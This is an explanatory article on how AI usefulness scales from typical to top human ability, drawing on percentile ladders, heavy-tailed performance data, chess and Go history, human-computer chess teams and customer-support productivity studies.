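# How the Usefulness of AI Changes from Typical Human Ability to Top Human Ability and Beyond

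## How AI ability is compared with typical and top human ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do many kinds of work that people are paid to do, such as writing software, answering customers' questions, reading medical scans and proving theorems. Researchers, companies and governments usually describe a system's ability by comparing it with people's, using terms such as "human-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman". The comparison matters because usefulness does not rise in proportion to ability. An AI as good as a typical worker can take over an enormous amount of typical work, while one as good as the best person in a field may achieve things that no amount of typical work could. An AI better than any person can do things nobody else can, but its users may have trouble telling whether it did them well.

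A typical performer is someone near the middle of those who do a job or task. A top performer is one of the few best people in a field, such as a leading mathematician or the best researcher at a company. An AI is superhuman at a task if it beats every human at it. It can be superhuman at one task without being good at others. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

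### Which humans?

"Human-level" means little unless the comparison group is specified. If one adult in a thousand practised a trade and everyone else was very bad at it, a program could outperform 99.9% of adults and still be worse than every practitioner. People variously compare AI with all adults, adults who have the relevant skill, professionals in the field, or the best few, and a company can make the same system look brilliant or mediocre by changing the group.

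The best-known attempt to pin the comparison down came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a conference paper that most people know by its subtitle, *Levels of AGI*, sorted AI systems by percentile. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person at most tasks.)

| Level | Standard | Examples the paper gives, each for a narrow task |
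|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4. Virtuoso ("Exceptional" since a 2025 revision) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
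| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better or worse on the rest. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT at level 1 overall, though they thought it was already competent at short essays and simple code. That rating is now out of date, but the levels are still useful terms for describing AI ability.

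Morris and colleagues kept autonomy on a separate scale from ability, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes autonomy possible but not compulsory, so a very able AI can still be non-autonomous and only advise the person who does the job.

The ladder has two weaknesses. First, its designers did not use comparison groups consistently. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with all adults rather than with illustrators. Second, level 4 covers everyone above the 99th percentile. In a profession of a million people, that is ten thousand people. Level 4 starts at the worst of them and level 5 starts above the best, so the handful of top performers have no level of their own. Whether this is a problem depends on how much people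 differ within that top one percent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has its own set of nine five-level scales, which end at full human equivalence.

### How far the best stand from the typical

Height follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the middle. The standard deviation (SD) measures the spread. One SD above the median is about the 84th percentile, and only about one person in 740 is more than three SDs above the median. If output at work followed this curve, the 99th percentile would be a reasonably good approximation of the very top. But in a heavy-tailed distribution, a few people produce a very large share of the total output, and someone at the 99th percentile may be far below the best.

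In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether performance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, among 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they counted articles in the five leading journals of each field between 2000 and 2009. Among 25,006 agricultural researchers, a normal distribution predicts that about 35 would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Among 3,313 people with a Grammy nomination, it predicts that about 5 would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

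From this they concluded that individual performance follows a power law, which has an extremely heavy tail. The bell curve does seem to fit these measures poorly, but the evidence for a power law is weaker. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only researchers with at least one such article, which cut off the bottom of the distribution before they fitted any curves, and they compared only two curves. Spain, Credé and colleagues replied in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (2017) that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. They also added the lognormal distribution to the comparison, which is heavy-tailed but less extreme than a power law.

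Newer evidence mostly favours the lognormal. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) fitted different distributions to the victories of German fighter aces in the Second World War, the research grants of American biologists and computer scientists, and the medals of Olympic swimmers and fencers. The lognormal fit best in all five groups. A power law fit best only in unusual periods, for instance among pilots who entered combat in 1940, when well-trained Germans met less prepared opponents. Even under a lognormal, the gap between typical and top performers is large. The median ace had 16 victories and the leading one had 353, in a sample that included only aces.

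Daniel and Todd's 2021 research review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, found that in simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% of workers produce 3 to 3.7% of the output, or three to four times the average per person. In heavy-tailed fields, the share produced by the top 1% ranged from 4% to over 80%. At the upper end, each of them produces about 80 times as much as the average worker.

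*How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, attributes much of the difference to how the factors behind output combine. If the factors add together, strengths and weaknesses average out and extreme results are rare. If they multiply, as in ability times effort times social skill, someone who is twice as good on each of five factors produces 32 times as much. A chain of steps that must all succeed has the same effect. With twenty steps, a worker who gets each one right 95% of the time completes the whole chain 36% of the time, while a worker at 99% completes it 82% of the time. Joo and co-authors, using 229 datasets from research, sales, manufacturing and other occupations, also found power laws more often where jobs were complex and gave workers more autonomy.

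Luck and fame also produce heavy tails, which makes it hard to infer ability from output. Lottery payouts are extremely heavy-tailed, even though winning takes no skill. Best-selling authors sell books partly because they are already popular, and scientists cite papers that other scientists cite. An AI that wrote as well as a famous novelist would not automatically gain the novelist's readers. The part of the gap that matters for AI is the part that could have been predicted in advance from people's abilities, and after their review Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that this part is heavy-tailed in many fields. They think the evidence is clearest in science. In mathematics, for example, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later achievement.

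### Is the human range wide or narrow?

A separate argument concerns how wide the human range is on an absolute scale of intelligence, with mice near the bottom and an unknown upper end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, places the village idiot and Einstein very close together, with the chimpanzee far below both. On this view, AI should pass through the human range quickly, since the step from mediocre to brilliant is tiny compared with the distance AI has to cover to reach that range.

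*The range of human intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues instead that human ability varies widely. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the most productive researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In the board games with good records of AI progress, AI took decades to go from weak human play to the best, though AI Impacts admits that board games may be unusual.

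The strongest argument that the range of human ability is narrow is that human brains are nearly identical in design, so an engineer who could build a dull one should be close to building a brilliant one. AI Impacts replies that every generation brings new harmful mutations, which spread people out below the peak whether or not the peak is hard to raise. Breaking a random part makes most machines worse, but that isn't evidence that they were easy to design or are easy to improve. AI Impacts accepts that if people would vary a lot in any case, the variation is weak evidence either way about how fast AI will improve.

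Part of this dispute may come from measuring different things. The psychologist David Wechsler reported in 1935 that on measures with a true zero, the best person in a thousand typically exceeds the worst by a factor of only two or three. But if output were the product of five capacities that each differed by a factor of 2.5, it would differ almost a hundredfold. People could therefore differ little in their basic capacities but greatly in what they get done, and the difference in what they get done is mostly what matters for the usefulness of AI.

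### When many typical workers can replace one top performer

In some work, workers' output adds up. If the best clerk handles three times as many forms as a typical clerk, three typical clerks can replace the best one, and an employer cares only about the price. In such work, an AI at typical human level is nearly as useful as one at top human level if it is cheap and plentiful.

Other work depends on the best attempt. A thousand failed proofs of a theorem are worth about as much as none, and one correct proof is worth everything. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All n of them fail with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

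1 − (1−p)^n

If a typical performer's chance of success on each try is p = 0.001, a thousand tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). A top performer with p = 0.1 needs only ten tries to reach 65%. About a hundred typical attempts are therefore worth one excellent attempt, which is a large number but a feasible one, especially if software makes the attempts. If p = 0, no number of tries will succeed. It is hard to tell whether p is zero or one in a billion, though the difference matters a great deal.

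The formula overstates the benefit of many attempts in two ways. First, it assumes that attempts are independent, which they seldom are. A success rate of one in a thousand could mean that each attempt at any problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, or that one problem in a thousand is easy and the rest are out of reach. In the second case, a thousand attempts at every problem still solve only 0.1% of them. Copies of a single AI model share their training and blind spots, so they are probably closer to the second case than a crowd of different people would be. Second, someone has to recognize the success. A computer can check any number of candidate formal proofs, but nobody can check a thousand business strategies that way, and an owner who picks one at random has only a 0.001 chance of success.

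Markets can turn additive work into best-attempt work. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review borrowed an example from the economics of superstars. A publisher of an economics textbook should hire the best author available, because almost nobody buys the tenth-best textbook, but a local landscaping company does fine without the world's best landscaper. The cases differ because every customer can have a copy of the same book, while a landscaper can work in only one garden at a time.

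### Quality, speed and copies

An AI can be more useful than a person because its work is better, it works faster, or there are more copies of it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly distinguishes between quality, speed and collective superintelligence. In the formula, better work raises p and more copies raise n.

Speed also raises n, and it can shorten work that can't be divided among copies. If a project has a hundred steps and each depends on the result of the one before, an AI that works ten times as fast as a person finishes in a tenth of the time. Ten copies at human speed finish no sooner than one, unless they can split up the individual steps. Speed stops helping when the steps involve waiting for something else, such as a crop to grow or a court to rule. Whatever causes the wait is then the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however much the other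 inputs grow.

AI models can get better results by making more attempts at a problem, up to a point. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy, after trying each puzzle 1,024 times. This cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, compared with about five dollars for a person. Comparisons of AI and human ability should therefore include cost.

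### People on an AI scale

Percentile ladders need a test that both people and AI systems have taken, and any single test wears out once the best systems get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single scale. Ho (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method with three co-authors. Each AI model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is an S-shaped curve:

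score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C−D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. This allows comparisons between two models that never took the same test. The resulting scale has no natural unit, and Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number".

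In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed groups of people on the same scale as AI models. The lab collected people's scores on the same benchmarks and entered each group into the calculation as if it were another AI model. It then drew a straight line through the three best AI models at each date to see when the line crossed each group's score.

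| Group | Who belongs to it | Capability | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Online crowd workers, other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in a different field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists, expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Expert groups, by majority vote or team score | 2.97 | Nearly there in March 2026 |
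| Top performer | Elite performers or the best result on record | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The strongest AI in the database, OpenAI's GPT-5, stood at 2.81. Pooling experts into a committee covers only about a fifth of the distance from a single expert to a top performer, as one would expect if the hardest questions are best-attempt work with a p near zero.

That reading relies on very few scores, though. Most groups have two to four. The top-performer group has two: one from the best player of GeoBench, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken, and one from a three-time gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90% on a set of hard school-competition problems. The lab's definition of the group mentions winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, but the data include no Fields medallist's score. The largest uncertainty in the forecast is probably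 the top performer's true ability, which the lab says its 95% interval, May 2027 to March 2028, does not take into account.

A reader objected that the headline claims cannot be true, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The lab replied that it never claimed AI could replace these people, only that real experts took these tests under time limits and did worse than the leading models. Both have a point. The tests consist of closed questions with known answers, while a job is more like the twenty-step chain above, where outperforming an expert at fifteen steps does not finish the work if the other five go wrong.

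### The uneven ability profile

Placing people and AI systems on a single scale causes a deeper problem because AI systems have an uneven ability profile, meaning that one system is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly also answer a common-sense question about where a ball will roll, but AI systems often manage the first and fail the second. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to drop 8 of its 38 benchmarks to get a sensible ranking. Most of the 8 were tests that are easy for people and were hard for AI. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken the very hard ones.

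Several groups have stopped measuring AI ability on a single scale. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, by Zhou and co-authors, describes a method that uses 18 rubrics to profile each AI system's strengths and limits, then uses the profile to predict how the system will do on new tasks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a follow-up from the lab behind the human baselines at the end of August 2026, fits four abilities instead of one. The fourth, based on old question-and-answer tests, has no scores from current models and can be ignored, but the other three give very different results.

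On scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI had probably passed every human group. On a test of hazardous chemistry, PhD-level chemists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, though the lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic tasks, where the AI works through a long job by itself, the best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist, and on trend they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On fluid intelligence, tested with abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average human but below experts, and were not projected to match the top performer until mid-2028. Separate dates for each ability had replaced the old forecast of October 2027. That forecast was already too late for mathematics, where by November 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures that the best mathematicians had been unable to prove.

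These dates are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and four of its ten runs reached a different answer, in which AI was about to pass all the human groups on agentic tasks but was still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The model also adds abilities together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. Many jobs need all their skills at once, so the weakest skill sets the limit. The lab tried to model this by multiplying abilities instead of adding them, but could not get the calculation to converge.

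## Chess and Go, from amateur level to far beyond the champions

Chess and Go avoid most of these measurement problems. Each is a single task with fixed rules and a clear result, and people and programs can play each other directly. In both games, programs have gone from beginner level to far above the world champion, so we can look back at what they were useful for at each level.

### Elo ratings

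Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player who is 400 points ahead expects about 0.91.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800, an average player's at 1500 and professional level at 2200. The highest human rating on record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The best program was rated 3558 in July 2020. With a rating gap of 676, Carlsen could expect to score about 2 points in 100 games against it, equivalent to four draws and 96 losses. A beginner would do about equally badly against an average player. The comparison is rough, because chess programs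 get their ratings mostly from games against each other.

An average player could expect about one point from 2,850 games against Carlsen. A crowd of average players can't easily make up for this by making more attempts, as they might when searching for a proof, because each move allows only one try and a single bad move can lose the game.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

| Step | Chess | Go |
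|---|---|---|
| First program | 1957 (first complete one) | 1968 |
| Human beginner | 1957 | Before 1987 |
| Strong amateur or master | 1981 | 2011 |
| First win over a top champion | 1997 | 2016 |
| Better than every human | 2006 | 2017 |
| From beginner to superhuman | About 49 years | More than 30 years |

The early dates have the weakest support. The rating of about 800 for the 1957 chess program comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find its sources. The 1981 master rating belonged to Cray Blitz, which beat a master at the Mississippi state championship, according to a blog history of *human computer chess matches* (2018).

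There are two defensible dates for when chess programs became superhuman. Another page by AI Impacts uses 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But a player can win a match against a stronger opponent. The later date is the year when a program, Rybka, first had a higher rating than any human, with 2902 against Kasparov's 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* traces programs on ordinary home computers from a rating of 1631 in 1984, slightly better than an average player, to above the best humans in 2005.

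*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which seldom played in tournaments. The later record is much clearer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In October 2017 a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which implies a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. Because the new version lost only 11 of those games, Grace points out that it should have been stronger than Ke Jie if he would have lost to the May version more than 11% of the time.

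AI Impacts uses such timelines as evidence that the human range is wide, but programs spent most of that time in the lower part. Go programs took more than 24 years to get from beginner to strong amateur, and only about six more to pass the champion. In chess, the upper part took longer, about 25 years from the first master rating to superhuman play.

### What programs were good for at each level

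A chess program's usefulness depended on its user's strength as well as its own. In 1968 David Levy, an international master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978 against the strongest program of the time. In 1984 a home program rated 1631 was too weak to be useful to a grandmaster, but it was already a suitable opponent for an average player. In Go, people preparing to qualify as professionals could train with the program Zen by about 2014.

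Once programs were about as strong as the best players, even champions could use them to check their preparation and find mistakes in their past games. Broadcasters also ran engines alongside live games. Nickel (2014) complained in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that this sometimes gave viewers the impression that the engines knew everything.

People can also judge human moves against those of a program far above the champions. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains that this requires superhuman ability because a program only as good as the players can't be used to tell when they have become better than it. A superhuman program can be used to measure how much of the gap they have closed. At this level, people use the program to find their own mistakes instead of looking for the program's.

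### Human-computer teams

For some years a person and a program together were stronger than either alone. Kasparov pioneered Advanced Chess, in which players may consult a computer during the game, and top players played it at León in Spain from 1998 to 2002. Freestyle tournaments, which began in 2005, let a team use any people, programs and computers. Chess players call such a team a centaur.

In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen lists four ways people helped chess programs: they cut off useless lines of analysis, noticed where programs disagreed and made them look deeper there, managed the clock, and set traps in openings that the opposing program was likely to play. The human partners did not usually overrule the programs on chess grounds. Their skills were closer to a supervisor's than a player's, and some of the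 best players lacked them. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005, according to the blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura did less well. An article published by the company Optum repeats Cowen's explanation that Nakamura did not trust the machines enough.

The evidence that centaurs were better than computers alone is mixed even for the centaurs' best years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used the program Stockfish 4 to grade moves from the eight big freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, and from computer-only events of the same period. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But when Regan ranked performances by average error per move, a more direct measure of quality, centaurs took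 slightly fewer than half of the top places. This was mainly due to one set of computer matches, which allowed more thinking time than the freestyle events.

Games between centaurs and programs are a better test. In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, 30 entrants all played each other, with 90 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as centaurs or let a program play alone. Nickel, the tournament director, reported that after 18 of the 29 rounds the centaurs led the programs by 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws.

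By the Elo formula, this is an advantage of 40 points. But the centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and giving the two colours equal weight reduces the advantage to about 30 points. The best programs gained about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020, so the human partner added less strength than a year of progress in software and hardware. Even this advantage could be luck, since 37 tosses of a fair coin split 24 to 13 or more unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs only broke even against a private engine on very strong hardware, with four wins each and 22 draws.

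People who played these tournaments disagreed about when the human partner stopped helping. In November 2013 Cowen described a forum discussion in which some thought that people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did in correspondence chess, where a player might have a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, people had not been able to help for some time.

Players still disagreed about how much centaurs gained over engines alone after another large tournament in 2017. In the forum thread *$20,000 ICUC*, one player reported doing better as a centaur, partly by following intuition and choosing an attacking move when engines offered several options. Another agreed that centaurs were stronger, but called the gap between the top two centaurs and the best engines "negligible". A third, who developed software for chess openings, thought that most wins came from errors in prepared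 openings or from weak opponents, and warned that because so many games were drawn, mouse slips and lost connections could decide the results.

The date when human partners stopped adding strength to chess programs probably depends on the time limit. At 90 minutes a game, the human partner probably still added strength in 2008, added little by 2014 and made almost no difference by 2017. There is no good basis for setting a date for correspondence chess. *chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the claim that human-machine teams have an advantage is hard to refute because there is so little data.

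The person in a centaur can make it play worse than its program would alone, because passing on the moves takes time and people make mistakes. In principle the difference should never be large, since the person can always play the move the program suggests. Software has also taken over choosing which program to trust. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a DeepMind system that combines up to ten AI players, each trained for a different strategy. It plays better than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program it was developed from, which learned chess by playing against itself.

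### What people learned from superhuman play

Human players kept improving after programs had passed them, and in Go they began to improve faster. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move they had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. Their score for the human move was

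100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

The scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. After superhuman programs arrived, moves were on average about 0.6 percentage points better than before. That gain is small for a single move, but it can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

The moves that took players out of known sequences improved more. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that led to a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before 2016, these moves were on average 0.61 points worse than all other moves. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse, and players made them earlier in the game.

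Several checks suggest that players did more than memorize the programs' moves. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but a coincidence seems unlikely because the quality of play had barely changed in the previous 66 years.

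Watching AlphaGo win doesn't seem to have been enough for Go players to improve. The essayist Karlsson points out that the improvement began about 18 months after the match with Lee Sedol, when Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, came out. Players could then use tools that showed a program's reasoning on any position they liked. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* also found that seeing the reasoning appears to help. This suggests that how much people learn from a superhuman system depends on their access to it as well as its strength.

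Consulting a program still only answers questions that a player thinks of asking. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that the program used and people did not. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, describing a direction in the program's internal activity. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal activity at the same step of a preferred and a rejected line, they searched for the simplest v such that, at every step,

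v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

A direction of this kind picks out something that is more present in the plans AlphaZero prefers.

To test whether these directions were useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it did better in new positions. They removed 97.6% of the directions this way. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

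Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
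| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight without ending up worse off.

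The experiment had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a proof of concept. Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

### Professional players, and why other work may differ

People are still interested in professional chess, even though cheap programs can beat every professional. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, reports that more people play than ever before and that the world championship has larger audiences, both in person and online. Anyone who wants to see stronger games can watch programs play. Wilkenfeld described in *The New Atlantis* how the chess world followed Carlsen's title match in London while much better players, all of them programs, were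 competing online.

The programs did change the professionals' work. All 12 classical games of that match were drawn, and many people blamed preparation with engines, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Carlsen later chose not to defend his title and promoted a form of chess with random starting positions, which makes memorized engine analysis almost useless. (It is also called freestyle chess, but it has nothing to do with centaurs.) The popularity of chess doesn't prove that the typical professional earns more, because a few stars may get most of the extra money when anyone can watch the best players online.

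Few other jobs have this protection. Spectators want to see a person win, whereas someone who needs a tax return or a scan result mostly wants it to be right. Games are also unusually easy for AI to learn, because the rules never change, every game ends with a definite result, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. AlphaZero needed less than 24 hours to go from random play to superhuman chess. A program can't practise running a hospital this way. Kasparov said in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that any game covers only "a very limited area of human intelligence".

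Extra ability may also stop being useful sooner in a game than in medicine or mathematics, which have no obvious limit to how good a result can be. In the Freestyle Battle, 72.5% of the games between centaurs were draws. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as many players believe, even a much better program could not beat a perfect opponent.

Cowen nevertheless drew a lesson for jobs from freestyle chess. Someone who helps a program read medical scans might correct its mistakes for thirteen years, find it a little harder each year, and then one day add nothing. A few hundred games of chess are enough to show roughly when the human partner has stopped helping, but in jobs where it takes years to find out whether a decision was right, an employer could easily keep the partner too long or dismiss them too early.

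## Customer support, where AI passes on the skill of experienced workers

Customer support is an ordinary job where performance is almost as easy to measure as it is in chess. Agents handle thousands of similar conversations, their employers record everything, and it's usually clear within an hour whether the customer's problem is solved. As with clerks, a team's total output is the sum of what each agent produces.

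### A chat assistant at a software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version 2025) studied 5,172 support agents across 3 million text chats. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, worked for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. They answered questions about payroll, taxes and lost passwords. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

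The company introduced an AI tool that read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. It used a model from OpenAI's GPT family. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, so the AI did not act on its own.

Most agents got the tool between autumn 2020 and early 2021, but not all at once. Only two trainers ran the three-hour introductory sessions, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. In the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and about 70% had it in January 2021. For several months, then, people with and without AI were doing the same job side by side. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this to estimate the equation

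y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the performance of agent i in month t. The term δ_t is the effect of whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and α_i is the agent's usual performance. X_it is the agent's experience, and ε_it is noise. AI_it is 1 if the agent has the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the tool.

| Outcome | Average before AI | Change with AI |
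|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | No real change |

Nearly all of the gain came from speed, including handling more chats at the same time. The company did not choose at random who got the tool first, so managers could have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. But in a small pilot in August 2020, 22 agents chosen at random to get the tool improved by a similar amount.

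### Who gained

The benefit varied greatly with agents' skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the tool, and divided them into five equal groups. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with AI. The strongest fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

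Experience made a similar difference, even between agents of equal skill. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents started at about 1.8 resolutions per hour. They took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without the tool, and two months if they had it from their first day. The tool may explain only part of that difference, because the agents who eventually got it were already somewhat faster than those who never did.

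### How the skill got from one agent to another

The tool's developer trained it on past conversations, each labelled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. Top agents do many things that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which is slower at first but avoids spending half an hour on the wrong one. The tool could learn such habits from the transcripts without anyone describing them, and suggest them to a beginner during a chat. Managers had been giving feedback once a week, and it was often no more specific than telling an agent to be quicker.

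Several findings fit this explanation. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Weak and strong agents also began to write more alike. The similarity between their chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This is a substantial change, since even a single agent's chats from different months scored only 0.67 before the tool arrived.

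Agents also seem to have learned from the tool rather than just copied its suggestions. When the tool was down, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for only one month were hardly any faster, and those who ignored most of its suggestions never improved during outages. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy.

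If an agent works at level r, the tool's advice is at level s, and the agent follows a share a of it, then as a rough approximation

gain ≈ a(s − r)

The gain shrinks as the agent's skill approaches the tool's, and becomes a loss when the agent is more skilled than the tool. The gap between agent and tool also affects the gain for different kinds of problem. Chats about the most common topics, such as password resets, became about 10% shorter, because even weak agents already knew how to handle them. Chats about moderately rare topics shortened the most, by 14%. Those about the rarest topics shortened by 11%, probably because the tool had seen too few examples to help as much.

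The best agents did worse with the tool, even though they were free to ignore it. Like the other agents, they followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or that sending an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one.

A tool may also make good workers worse by disrupting their routine, even if its advice is sound. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which randomly gave some of its support agents a tool that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents again gained the most, but among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. These top agents used the tool less than others and were more sceptical of it, so they were probably not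 relying on it too much. But when they used it, they spent longer away in other chats and answered more slowly later on.

Ni and colleagues also found that, on average, the tool made chats faster and customers happier, but it did not change how many came back with the same problem. A company that looked only at ratings would wrongly conclude that AI had made its support better at solving problems.

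### Kenyan entrepreneurs, where the stronger half did better

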